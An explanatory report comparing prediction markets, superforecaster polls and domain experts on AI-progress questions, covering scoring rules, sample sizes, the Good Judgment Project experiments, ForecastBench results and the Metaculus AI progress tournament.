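# Prediction Markets and Expert Forecasters on Near-Term AI Questions: What the Track Records Show

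## How AI forecasts are made, scored and compared

Forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) come from three main sources: prices on prediction markets, the pooled estimates of people with good forecasting records, and the opinions of AI specialists. These forecasts are usually probabilities or dates, and they often differ between sources. The obvious way to choose between the sources is by past accuracy, which can be measured only on questions that already have an answer. The best-known questions about AI, such as the year machines will match skilled people across most intellectual work, mostly have no answer yet. The usable records come from questions with a short horizon, meaning a short time between the forecast and the date its outcome becomes known.

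### Questions that come due

A short-horizon AI timeline question is about what AI will have done, or when it will do it, within months or a few years. Each question has written rules, which someone later applies to decide the official answer, called the resolution. Many of these questions are about a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks used to test AI systems. For example, in Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*, users of the forecasting site estimated the best score that AI would reach by December 31, 2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix. Twelve people answered, and their combined estimate was 89.3%. Surveys of this kind also cover company revenue and public opinion, as in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

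Other questions are about when AI will first reach a milestone. On Metaculus' *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* (2024), 21 forecasters gave a median date of December 1, 2025. An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system behind chatbots, and the Olympiad is the leading mathematics contest for school students. The combined forecast spanned a wide range, with a quarter of the probability before late June 2025 and another quarter after mid-September 2026, including almost 10% after the start of 2030.

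Traders also bet on when a company will release a named model, or on which company will be ahead by some date. Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* contract pays out on the company that tops the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, which ranks models by users' votes. If companies tie and the other tie-breaks fail, alphabetical order decides, so Google would beat xAI. Traders in that market are therefore forecasting a leaderboard and its rules, which is narrower than forecasting which company has the best model.

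### From many opinions to one number

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price can be read as a probability. Kalshi, a US exchange that takes real money, gives an example in *How are prices determined?* One trader pays 70 cents for "Yes", another pays 30 cents for "No", and the winner collects the combined dollar. Someone who thinks the true chance is 80% expects to gain 10 cents on every "Yes" bought at 70, and buying pushes the price up. The price stops moving when nobody willing to stake more money thinks either contract is underpriced.

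Turning live orders into a single probability takes a convention. Polymarket, another real-money exchange, displays the midpoint between the highest offer to buy and the lowest offer to sell. With a bid of 34 cents and an ask of 40, the site shows 37%, although a buyer would have to pay 40. When the gap exceeds 10 cents, Polymarket shows the last traded price instead. In a quiet market that price may be old, so the number on the screen can be one that no trader currently stands behind. (Some markets avoid the problem with an automated market maker, software that always quotes a price, and on contracts that settle years away the cost of tying up money also distorts the price.)

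Manifold users trade in mana, a play currency with no cash value. Every user starts with some for free, and Manifold says traders compete for social prestige and a sense of progress. Ahmed's *Manifold Predictions Review* reports that the site also ran a cash-prize scheme but ended it in February 2025. Users write the questions, so the questions vary widely and some have loosely worded rules.

In a prediction poll, also called a forecasting tournament, people state probabilities directly rather than trading. The organisers score them, and a formula combines their forecasts into one, called the aggregate forecast. Metaculus works this way and says it is not a prediction market. Its forecasters stake no money, though some of its tournaments pay prizes for accuracy. The site's headline figure, the community prediction, is the median of all forecasters on a question, with more weight on recent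 forecasts. In Metaculus' worked example, Alex gives 80%, Bailey 60% and Cedar 20%, so the community prediction is 60%. The plain average would be 53%, because Cedar's low forecast lowers the average more than the median. When Bailey withdraws, the community prediction falls to 50%. Even with a dozen forecasters, as in the survey above, one person joining or leaving can still change the result noticeably.

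Some organisers do more than take a median. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Crowd Prediction Systems*, describe the recipe of the Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed in tournaments run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. The team kept only the more recent forecasts on each question and gave heavier weights to people with better records. It then pushed the average away from 50%, a step called extremizing, with the formula

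p̂ = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

where p is the average and a is a number that the team estimated from earlier seasons. For its ordinary teams a was 1.5, which turns an average of 80% into 89%. The usual reason for doing this is that each forecaster holds back a little for want of information that others in the group have. An average keeps all of that caution even when the group as a whole knows enough to be bolder.

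The same project gave the name "superforecasters" to people selected for top accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, originally the best 2% of a season. Metaculus has a comparable group, the Pro Forecasters, chosen for strong records and for explaining their reasoning clearly. The community prediction is different from either group's forecasts because anyone who signs up can contribute to it.

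A domain expert is a person chosen for knowledge of the subject, whatever their forecasting record. Surveys of experts usually ask each participant once and report the median. Sometimes a single specialist goes on record instead. On Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, the researcher Ajeya Cotra published a review of forecasts registered on December 13, 2024 for the end of 2025, covering benchmarks, revenue, risk ratings and public concern. Earlier research cited by Atanasov and colleagues found surprisingly little relation between forecasting accuracy and education, professional experience or eminence. That research was mostly about politics and economics, though, and AI researchers may know more about the next year's models than political scientists know about the next year's wars. The finding is therefore a reason to check the experts' record on AI, but only weak evidence of what that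 record will show.

Markets and polls are methods, while superforecasters and domain experts are kinds of people. A superforecaster can trade on Polymarket, and an AI researcher can enter a Metaculus tournament. If a superforecaster poll beats a public market, the result alone doesn't show whether the people or the method was responsible.

### Scoring a probability

An 80% forecast can be sound even if the event doesn't happen, so forecasts need a scoring rule that gives partial credit and that people cannot game. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* shows how an obvious rule fails. Suppose a forecaster's score is the probability they gave to the actual outcome, and the question is whether a fair die will land on six. An honest forecast of 17% scores 0.72 on average, but a dishonest 5% scores 0.80. A rule is "proper" if honesty gives the best expected score, and both common rules are proper.

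The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), averaged over questions. Lower scores are better. The log score is based on the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Higher scores are better, and the maximum on a yes-or-no question is 0.

| Stated probability | Brier, event happens | Brier, event fails | Log, event happens | Log, event fails |
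|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | −0.36 | −1.20 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | −0.22 | −1.61 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −4.61 |

The two rules differ most at the extremes. If a forecaster goes from 99% to 99.9% and is wrong, the Brier score, which cannot exceed 1, barely changes, but the log score falls from −4.6 to −6.9. One overconfident miss can therefore ruin a forecaster's log score for a whole tournament. Atanasov and colleagues use an older version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, because it adds the squared gap for "no" to the squared gap for "yes". For yes-or-no questions, readers have to halve those figures before comparing them with scores on the 0-to-1 scale.

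Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match the frequency of events. If a forecaster gives 70% to each of ten events and seven happen, the forecaster is perfectly calibrated on that set; if only four happen, the forecaster was overconfident by 30 percentage points. Good calibration does not take much knowledge. In an AI forecasting tournament that Metaculus ran in the second quarter of 2025, 80% of the yes-or-no questions resolved "No". A forecaster who answered 20% to every question without reading any of them would have had perfect calibration and a Brier score of 0.16. On Metaculus' main feed, where about 70% of questions resolve "No", answering 30% every time would take no more skill but would score 0.21. Brier scores from different sets of questions therefore cannot be compared directly.

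Metaculus adjusts for question difficulty with its Peer score, which is 100 times the average difference between a forecaster's log score and those of everyone else on the same question. Hard questions lower everyone's log scores, so the difficulty largely cancels out. But a Peer score also depends on how good the other forecasters are, so beating a weak field by 10 points is no evidence that a forecaster would beat a strong one.

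### How many questions it takes

Suppose the true chance of each event in a series is 80%. A forecaster says 80% every time, while the market price stands at 70%. The forecaster is exactly right and the market is off by ten points, which would be a large and valuable edge in practice. When an event happens, the forecaster's Brier score is better by 0.05 (0.04 against 0.09). When it fails, the forecaster's score is worse by 0.15 (0.64 against 0.49). The average advantage is

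0.8 × 0.05 − 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.01 per question.

The standard deviation of that advantage, its typical swing from one question to the next, is 0.08. The standard error of the average over n independent questions is 0.08 divided by the square root of n. A common threshold for taking a difference seriously is two standard errors. The gap of 0.01 reaches that threshold when the square root of n is 16, which requires 256 questions.

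Over ten questions, the market would come out ahead about 32% of the time, even though its probability was off on every one. Even 256 questions only bring the expected gap up to the threshold, and luck would leave the measured gap below it in roughly half of such contests. The number of questions required rises steeply as the disagreement shrinks. If the true chance is p and the rival is off by d, it is 16p(1 − p)/d². A market at 50% instead of 70% would require about 29 questions, while a market at 75% would require 1,024.

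All of this assumes independent questions, but AI questions are correlated. One strong new model can raise the record on SWE-bench Verified and half a dozen other benchmarks in the same week. A forecaster who expected fast progress then scores well on all of those questions for being right about one thing. For example, if the score differences on 20 questions have a pairwise correlation of 0.3, the 20 questions carry about as much information as three independent ones. Metaculus gives strongly correlated questions less weight in its tournaments for this reason. Most published AI records contain far fewer than 256 questions even before correcting for correlation.

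### What makes a comparison fair

The accuracy of two forecasting sources can be properly compared only on questions that both have answered. An analysis of Kalshi and Polymarket in the magazine Asterisk (2026) covered thousands of markets, but too few of their questions also appeared on Manifold or Metaculus for a proper comparison. Its author, formerly Metaculus' chief technology officer, concluded that the real-money exchanges had not demonstrated higher accuracy than earlier methods. The overlap was also too small to show that the earlier methods were more accurate.

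For a fair comparison, the forecasts also need to be from the same date. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* lists two starting scores for FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely hard mathematics problems: 2% before OpenAI announced its o3 model on December 20, 2024, and 24% after. Forecasting the 2025 score was therefore much harder on December 13 than on December 25. Similarly, a market price that updates throughout the day has an advantage over a month-old survey simply because it is more recent.

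Asterisk scored prices 7, 30 and 90 days before each market settled. For questions with a deadline, this makes the scoring date depend on the answer. A question on whether AI will do something by December 31 can resolve "Yes" in July, but it can resolve "No" only at the end of the year. Metaculus avoids this problem by averaging each score over the whole period it announced in advance and giving the days after an early resolution a score of zero.

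Markets with similar titles can have different resolution rules. In July 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) announced that its AI had reached the gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad. On Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on this Olympiad by the end of 2025?*, the answer for that contest was "Yes". The contract on Polymarket Explorer's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* named two specific AI prizes as its resolution source, and its latest trades priced "No" at 99.9 cents. Someone who read those prices as a forecast of whether AI would reach gold level would score Polymarket's traders as badly wrong, when they were pricing a different event.

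Resolving even similarly worded questions can require judgment. On Kalshi, a staff member decides whether the facts meet the criteria, while Polymarket has a more complicated process, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*. The two exchanges reached different answers on whether the rapper Cardi B's dancing at the 2026 Super Bowl was a "performance". Polymarket ruled that it was, while Kalshi in effect gave refunds, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kalshi, Polymarket Diverge on Handling of Iran War Predictions* (2026).

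Finally, nobody may drop questions after seeing who did well on them. Metaculus leaves a question unscored if the facts stay unclear or if events overturn an assumption behind it, which does not harm a comparison as long as the question is removed for every source. Comparisons suffer more when forecasters skip the hard questions. Atanasov and colleagues explain that when forecasters in the Good Judgment Project skipped a question, the project gave them the average score of the active forecasters in their group, so that skipping gave them no advantage.

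Picking forecasters after seeing their results is the same mistake in another form. Metaculus avoided it in 2025 when it compared AI forecasting programs ("bots") with ten of its Pro Forecasters. It chose the ten best bots on 255 questions that the Pros never saw, then compared the two teams' medians, or the nearest equivalent, on 93 questions that both had answered. It hid the Pros' forecasts so that no bot could copy them. The Pros won by 20 points on a scale like the Peer score, with a 95% confidence interval from 11 to 29. The 93 questions were enough to establish that the Pros were better, but too few to establish whether the bots were falling behind. The Pros' lead had been 11 points three quarters earlier, and the two confidence intervals overlapped.

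## Markets against selected forecasters on the same questions

Most of the controlled evidence is about geopolitics, and most of it comes from one competition. Between 2011 and 2015, IARPA, the US intelligence research agency, had five university groups forecast about 500 events over four seasons of about nine months each. Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets* mentions questions such as whether a world leader would stay in power and which countries the World Health Organization would declare free of Ebola. The Good Judgment Project won the competition and also ran experiments with its thousands of volunteers. It put some in a prediction market and others in prediction polls, and asked both groups the same questions.

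### Ordinary forecasters, assigned at random

Pavel Atanasov, a psychologist on the project, led the first comparison, which appeared in 2017 as *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*. More than 2,400 people forecast 261 events over two seasons. The project randomly assigned each person to a market, a poll in which people worked alone, or a poll in which teams of up to 15 shared information. Traders competed on play-money earnings, and poll forecasters on Brier scores. The project had moved its superforecasters into a separate group, so the results are about ordinary volunteers.

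In both seasons the market price was more accurate than a simple average of the poll forecasts, but the team polls beat the market once the project combined them with its own weighting and extremizing formula. In Scientific American's *The Best Bet in Crowd Prediction*, Atanasov puts the reduction in error at 10 to 20 percent. The polls' lead was largest at the start of long questions, months before they resolved. In the last few weeks, the two methods were roughly tied.

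A later experiment, reported in *Are markets more accurate than polls?* (Dana, Atanasov and colleagues, 2019), removed differences between forecasters by collecting market prices and stated beliefs from the same people. The 535 volunteers, whom the project had placed in its market, had to state a probability for an event before they could complete an order. They traded and stated their beliefs on the same screen, across 113 yes-or-no questions.

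The scores here are on the older 0-to-2 Brier scale, where always answering 50% earns 0.50. The market price scored 0.227, and a plain average of the stated beliefs scored worse, at 0.283. Keeping only the most recent fifth of the beliefs improved the average's score to 0.249, weighting people by their past accuracy then brought it to 0.217, and extremizing brought it to 0.210. "Just asking" people for their beliefs was therefore more accurate than the market only when the answers were combined with these adjustments.

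The final gap between 0.227 and 0.210 could still be luck (p = 0.15). Averaging the price with the stated beliefs also scored 0.210, and that improvement over the price alone was significant (p = 0.004). The average stays close to the price, so its advantage varies less from question to question and is easier to distinguish from chance. It was better than the price on 85% of the questions. The price therefore missed some of the information in its traders' beliefs, which in theory it should fully reflect.

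Markets did beat surveys in another setting, apparently for a similar reason. *Predicting replicability* (2021) pooled four projects in which people forecast whether published scientific findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. Market prices were on the right side of 50% for 75 of 103 findings, and survey averages for 68. The surveys used plain averages, without weighting by past accuracy or extremizing. The market in the geopolitical tournament also beat a plain average, so the two results are compatible.

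### How a market arrives at its price

The market in the 2017 comparison was a continuous double auction, in which people trade only with each other. Each trader posts an offer to buy or sell at a chosen price, and a trade happens when two offers match.

The Good Judgment Project took the last traded price at midnight as the market's forecast. Suppose a contract pays $100 if an event happens. The best bid is $40, and the only sellers are offering 20 contracts at $55 each and another 30 at $62. A trader who thinks the event has a 70% chance buys all 50, and the last traded price becomes $62. The trader would pay more and can post a bid at $65, but the forecast stays at 62% until another seller turns up, which could take weeks on a neglected question.

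This is worse for questions that take months to resolve. Traders don't like to lock up their money for that long, so few post offers early on, which gives other traders less reason to look at the question.

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a remedy, the logarithmic market scoring rule. Under this rule, people trade with an automated market maker instead of with each other. Atanasov and colleagues give the formula that the project used:

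price of "Yes" = $100 × e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

Here y and n are the numbers of "Yes" and "No" contracts that traders have bought, and the organisers choose b. At the start y and n are both zero, so the price is $50. Each purchase of "Yes" raises y and therefore the price. A larger b makes the price move less for each contract.

The project set b at 250. If the first trader buys 100 "Yes" contracts, the price rises from $50 to $59.87, and the trader pays about $55 per contract on average. A trader who thinks the chance is 70% expects to profit by buying until the price reaches $70. No one else has to take part, so one well-informed person can correct a wrong price on a question that everyone else has ignored.

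The organiser pays for this convenience, because the market maker will sell to people who know better. Its largest possible loss on a yes-or-no question is b × ln 2 contracts, which at b = 250 is about $17,300 in the project's play money. Traders are also limited by their budgets. Each started the season with $10,000, and those first 100 contracts cost about $5,500. A newcomer who put everything into one new question could move its price only from 50% to about 66%. Prices under this rule can therefore stay too close to 50%. A smaller b would let traders move prices further, but careless trades would also have a larger effect.

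The project tested both designs in its third season, randomly assigning about 1,300 people to them at first and more later. Both markets covered the same 147 questions and had similar numbers of traders, with a median of 80 per question in the double auction and 74 in the market with the automated market maker. The automated version scored 0.211 and the double auction scored 0.245 (p = 0.024).

The double auction did worst relative to the other market on questions with fewer than 100 traders, while on busier questions the two scored about the same. This is suggestive at best, because the correlation between the number of traders and the gap in scores was weak (0.17) and traders chose their own questions. The pattern does fit Hanson's reasoning, and so does the timing, since the double auction lagged most early in a question and had nearly caught up by the end.

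### Small crowds of strong forecasters

By the fourth season the project had enough superforecasters to split them between the two methods. Of these, 122 traded in a market with the automated market maker and 139 worked in ten polling teams. Of the ordinary forecasters, 404 traded in a market of the same design and 430 worked in polling teams. All four groups forecast the same 136 questions. The scores below, from Atanasov and colleagues, are again on the 0-to-2 scale.

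| Forecasters | Market | Team poll |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.215 | 0.203 |
| Superforecasters | 0.173 | 0.156 |

Superforecasters beat crowds three times their size in both polls and markets. Their average advantage was 0.045, with a standard error of 0.010 (95% interval about 0.025 to 0.065). The polls' average advantage over the markets was 0.015 with the same standard error, so the interval runs from a 0.035 lead for the polls to a 0.005 lead for the markets (p = 0.13). This result, the paper's "statistical tie", rules out a large advantage for markets but not a moderate one for polls.

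Statistical refinements also couldn't close the gap between ordinary forecasters and superforecasters. A plain average of the superforecasters' poll answers scored 0.166, better than the 0.203 for ordinary forecasters' answers with every refinement applied. Two superforecaster teams, together about 24 to 28 people, were enough to beat the whole ordinary crowd.

Nearly all of the superforecasters' lead came from discrimination, which means they were better at giving higher probabilities to events that happened than to events that didn't. Their calibration was about the same as everyone else's, or slightly worse in their market, so checking whether their 70% forecasts came true 70% of the time would not have revealed their advantage.

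The superforecaster poll's small lead may owe little to polling. The project extremized the poll's forecasts but not the market's prices. When Atanasov and colleagues applied the same correction to the prices, the market's score improved from 0.173 to 0.161, which closed most of the gap to the poll's 0.156. The project also let veteran superforecasters choose between the poll and the market, and 85 of 107 chose the poll. Returning superforecasters had been more accurate than newly promoted ones in the previous season, so the poll probably had the stronger team. Poll forecasters could also talk to their teammates, while traders worked alone. A fair test of markets might let traders talk too.

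The best-known claim from the tournament, repeated by Penn Today, is that superforecasters beat US intelligence analysts by about 30 percent. technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb (2022), in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, went back to the underlying study and found that it had no group made up only of superforecasters. The winning forecast combined poll answers from the project's wider pool, using a formula that the researchers picked as the best of about twenty after seeing the results. The analysts' forecasts came from an internal market with low trading volume. When the project's own forecasters traded in a market, they did about as well as the analysts did in theirs. At least part of the 30 percent therefore comes from comparing a well-tuned poll with a thinly traded market.

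### Later comparisons with public markets

The tournament's markets all used play money and had hundreds of traders. Atanasov acknowledged in Scientific American that real money and thousands of traders might change the outcome. Later comparisons used public sites, which don't randomly assign people to forecasting methods, so these comparisons can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of who is forecasting.

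A bot copied 64 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus to Manifold. Over the time each question was open on both sites, the average Brier score was 0.084 for the Metaculus community prediction and 0.107 for the Manifold price, on the ordinary 0-to-1 scale. Metaculus scored better on 48 of the 64, and the difference was very unlikely to arise by chance if the questions were independent (p = 0.0001).

The questions weren't quite independent. The bot's operator had picked them by personal preference, and many concerned the war in Ukraine. A Metaculus employee did the analysis and disclosed the affiliation. The questions also suited Metaculus' users, and far more people forecast them there than on Manifold, where some of the markets had probably seen fewer than ten trades. Manifold's automated market maker means a trader can always correct a wrong price, but someone still has to notice it. The analysis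 therefore compared a poll of many forecasters with thinly traded markets, and it doesn't show how Manifold does with a comparable crowd.

Karvetski's *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim* compared Polymarket, where traders bet real money, with the professional superforecasters of Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project and supplied the comparison. It covered 25 interest-rate meetings of the US, European, British and Japanese central banks. Each forecast split its probability between a rise, a cut and no change. The superforecasters scored 0.102 and Polymarket 0.126, on a version of the 0-to-2 scale. They would have got the same scores by always giving the correct outcome 77% and 75%, respectively, and the rest to one other outcome.

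Karvetski matched the forecasts well, comparing them on the same days and keeping every meeting that both sources had covered. The weak point is that there were only 25 outcomes, and these were not fully independent because central banks often respond to the same inflation. The superforecasters were ahead on 76% of the 1,756 daily forecasts, but a source that is right about a meeting tends to stay right for weeks.

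A gap of 0.024 over 25 meetings adds up to 0.6, which a single surprise could produce if one side had given it 95% and the other 45%. The 76% makes it unlikely that one meeting explains the whole gap. Still, Karvetski gives no confidence interval, and Good Judgment sells forecasts by these same people. The result is decent evidence that Polymarket can be beaten on interest rates, but weak evidence about the size of the superforecasters' edge.

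### ForecastBench and the score for copying the market

A much larger comparison, *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), scores superforecasters, AI systems and the market price on one scale. The benchmark asks AI systems about events that haven't happened yet, so they can't have seen the answers in training. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, runs it and issues new questions every two weeks. Half of the 500 questions are "dataset questions", which software generates from sources such as economic statistics and records of armed conflict. The other half are "market questions" from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. ForecastBench uses each site's current crowd forecast as the "market price", though Metaculus, for one, is a poll.

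In July 2024, 39 superforecasters each answered 20 questions drawn at random from a set of 200, and some answered more. They had nine days, and about halfway through they could start reading and discussing each other's forecasts. A typical question received eight forecasts, and the benchmark uses the median. The superforecasters could see the market price as it stood on the day the organisers built the question set, ten days before the deadline. The organisers supply the same kind of frozen price to AI systems on the main leaderboard, which allows any tools.

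In the first results, the superforecasters scored 0.074 on market questions and a sample of the public scored 0.089. Those figures included unresolved questions. The organisers scored these by distance from the site's latest crowd forecast, so forecasters got the best score on them by agreeing with the crowd.

By August 2026, 57 of the superforecasters' 90 market questions had resolved. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's public data, reports a Brier score of 0.083 for the superforecasters on those 57 questions and 0.100 for the market prices on the day of the deadline. The superforecasters' advantage was 0.017, with a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.035.

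This comparison is the cleanest evidence here that strong forecasters can improve on a crowd price, because the dates match, the questions are identical and a neutral party chose them. However, the interval only just excludes zero. The superforecasters also knew an earlier price, and some mentioned it in their written explanations, so the test measures what skilled people can add to a market. Dana and colleagues found something similar when they blended prices with stated beliefs.

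Comparing newer AI systems with the superforecasters takes more work. The systems of 2024 answered the same questions as the superforecasters, but later ones have answered different questions. For market questions, ForecastBench subtracts the squared error of the deadline-day price from the squared error of the forecast. A negative result means that the forecaster beat the price. The published score, the Brier Index, converts the average of these differences, d, to a scale where 100 is perfect and always answering 50% earns 50:

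index = 100 × (1 − √(d + C))

C is the market's average Brier score over all the questions, which was 0.077 in August 2026. A forecaster who submitted the deadline-day price every time would have d = 0 and an index of 72.3. But forecasters receive the price from ten days earlier, which is slightly less accurate. Copying that price every time would score 70.9, which Dominus calls the copier line.

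| Forecast on market questions | Brier Index, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own AI runs, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same runs, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copy of the price supplied | 70.9 |
| Copy of the deadline-day price | 72.3 |
| Superforecaster median | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI, the best system named in July | 76.6 |

This line shows that an AI system with a score of 68 has done worse than a program that just repeats its input. Without it, the score would look respectable, only about eight points behind the superforecasters. Some systems come close to repeating their input. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reports that forecasts from GPT-4.5, then the best AI on market questions, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt and matched the price exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

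Scores on the index also change as new questions resolve. In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* gave 80.3 for the superforecasters and 75.8 for the best AI system. Copying the market price on deadline day would have scored 76.3. By August the superforecasters' score had fallen to 75.6, although their forecasts were unchanged, because C had risen by 37%.

Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 Cassi's system had become the first AI to move ahead of the superforecasters on market questions. On overall scores, the institute found no significant difference between the two (p = 0.41) and described the results as parity. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the humans had forecast once, two years earlier, while the AI systems kept improving. The institute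 had already listed this among its caveats and announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026.

Matching the superforecasters is not the same as beating the market, and the evidence that any AI has beaten the market is weaker than the table suggests. Dominus tested 527 entries against the market price. After a correction for multiple testing, 442 did significantly worse than the price and none did significantly better. Dominus says the entries lost to the price they were shown, but the test used the deadline-day price, which was ten days more recent. Against the price they were shown, 204 of the 273 entries on the public leaderboard (75%) scored no better than a forecast that copied it.

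Taken alone, Cassi's lead over the price looks solid, at 0.022 with a 95% interval from 0.006 to 0.040. Dominus argues that neither Cassi nor the superforecasters need a correction, because others had singled both out beforehand. That holds for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human comparison from the start, but not for Cassi, which the institute singled out because it topped this leaderboard on largely the same questions. About 90 entries might be no better or worse than the price. Chance alone would put about two of them clearly ahead, which matches the number observed.

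A claim to have beaten the market should report how much the forecaster's score differed from that of the market price on the same date, with an uncertainty interval, and how many other forecasters tried. A high score or rank is not enough. The same standard applies to AI systems that look up market prices themselves. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test in which an AI system matched the market on US interest-rate decisions, and the system's explanation for one forecast was that it had relied heavily on market-based trackers.

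### What carries over to questions about AI

None of these comparisons includes a separate score for AI questions, so applying their results to AI forecasts requires extrapolation, which is safer for some results than for others.

The finding about thin markets probably carries over to AI questions, because it depends on how trading works and not on the subject. It also holds in real-money markets. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) compared markets with statistical models built on opinion polls during the 2024 US elections. In the national race, every market source beat every model. But Kalshi's markets on individual House districts ran for only six days, attracted little money and were less accurate. AI questions often draw few forecasters too. The Metaculus question about Olympiad gold had 21, while the median question in the Good Judgment Project's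 markets had 74 or more traders. A market on an obscure AI benchmark is more like one on a House district than one on a presidential race, so its price deserves less trust.

The effect of the horizon is harder to apply to AI questions. Polls had their largest lead when resolution was months away, which would favour them for forecasts of AI progress a year ahead. But half of the project's questions lasted 82 days or less and three-quarters 153 days or less, so most of the evidence comes from questions much shorter than a year. That lead was also measured against a double-auction market. Against a market with an automated market maker, the polls' overall advantage was small enough to be due to chance.

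The formulas that made polls competitive need resolved questions, and AI has few of them. According to Atanasov, the project needed about twenty resolved questions per person before it could use track records to improve the combined forecast. Its formula then gave the most accurate ordinary forecaster about 16 times the weight of a middling one. Few people have answered twenty AI questions that have since resolved, and the release of a strong model affected many of those questions at once. Organisers can use track records from geopolitics, but this assumes that the skill transfers to AI.

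Extremizing is riskier still. It helps when forecasters hold different information, but people who forecast AI have often read the same announcements and charts. The right amount varied even within the IARPA tournament. The project used an exponent of 1.32 for its superforecasters' polls in the last season, while 1.75 would have been best for their market in hindsight. If a crowd forecasting AI gives 80% to events that happen 70% of the time, the avoidable part of its Brier score is 0.01. Extremizing with an exponent of 1.5 turns the 80% into 89% and raises that part to about 0.036. With no earlier seasons of AI questions to learn from, an organiser can't tell in advance whether the adjustment will help.

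Market prices may also be easier to improve on for AI questions than for typical ForecastBench questions. Half of the benchmark's market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, which left forecasters little room to improve on them. Dominus found that forecasters did better relative to the price when it was close to 50%, although the pattern was much weaker among the strongest entries. AI questions with uncertain outcomes, such as whether a system will reach a certain score by December, would give skilled forecasters more room to improve on the price, but also more room for error.

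The advantage of selected forecasters is the largest and most consistent result here, and the most important open question is whether it holds for AI. The project chose its superforecasters by their performance on geopolitical questions and then tested them on more geopolitical questions. On AI questions, their natural rivals are specialists. technicalities and colleagues looked for studies comparing a crowd of good forecasters with a crowd of experts and found only one, an unpublished study in which the forecasters won by about 3 percent. They suspected that expertise might help more in machine learning than in politics, because predicting what a larger model will be able to do requires some understanding of how such models improve. But they gave only a 40% probability to the idea that forecasting projects should turn to machine-learning professionals who enjoy forecasting.

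## Forecasts of AI progress on Metaculus and Hypermind, 2019 to 2023

The earliest large sets of scored forecasts about AI come from Metaculus. In July 2019 the foundation Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended a $100,000 contract with the site for work on the future of machine learning, according to Good Ventures' *Metaculus — AI Forecasting Tournament*. The foundation also recommended $121,124 for Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts, to collaborate on an AI tournament.

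### The AI progress tournament

Metaculus opened the tournament in December 2020, with three rounds of about 30 questions on the state of AI 6, 12 and 24 months ahead. The questions covered benchmarks, computing hardware, numbers of research papers and economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies. Prizes totaled $50,000, including $6,500 for essays. Each round also had some questions that would resolve only after the prizes had been paid, usually more than two years ahead (Metaculus, *Forecasting AI Progress*, 2020).

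People had two months to forecast the questions in a round, and they had to forecast all of them to win a prize, so they couldn't choose only the easy ones. Metaculus also barred them from forecasting the same questions on Hypermind. Keeping the two crowds separate would have allowed a comparison between them, but the main published analysis covers only Metaculus.

Prieto (2023) analyzed the tournament's forecasts in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had resolved unambiguously. Prieto scored the "Metaculus Prediction" as it stood when each question closed. The site calculated this aggregate alongside the community prediction, giving more weight to people with good records and extremizing the result.

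Most of the site's AI questions of this kind ask for a number, such as a benchmark score, and forecasters answer with a probability distribution. The log score for these questions compares the probability density a forecast gave the true value with the density a flat forecast would have given it. A flat forecast spreads its probability evenly over the allowed range. A score of zero means the forecast did exactly as well as the flat one.

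The tournament forecasts averaged 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all resolved questions of this type on Metaculus. If the logarithms are base 2, the tournament forecasts typically gave the true value about 1.6 times the density that a uniform forecast would, while forecasts across the whole site gave it about 4.5 times. Prieto concluded that Metaculus "narrowly beats chance" on these questions.

The two averages are not directly comparable, though, because many of the AI questions closed more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual on Metaculus. Forecasts that people can update until the week before the answer is known will naturally score better. Prieto's other figure, that about 70% of the forecasts beat the flat one, also sounds worse than it is. With two fair dice, even a forecast that gives each total its true probability beats a flat forecast on only two rolls in three, because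 the less likely totals sometimes come up.

Forecasts in an earlier series, from late 2019 and early 2020, scored much better, averaging 1.766 on numeric questions. The forecasters were a mix of top Metaculus users and AI safety specialists. But only 11 of the numeric questions had resolved, and they differed from the later series' questions, so we can't conclude from the gap that the earlier group was more skilled.

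### Testing for bias

The average score doesn't show whether forecasters expected too much progress or too little. To find out, Prieto looked at where the true value fell within each forecast distribution.

One question asked for the best score by June 14, 2021 on COCO, a benchmark for detecting objects in photographs. The forecast had a median of 57.36 and put half of its probability between 57.32 and 57.61. The answer was 58.70. The median was only 2% too low, but 97% of the forecast's probability lay below the true value, so the result sits at the 97th percentile. (A record-breaking paper had come out about a month after the question closed.)

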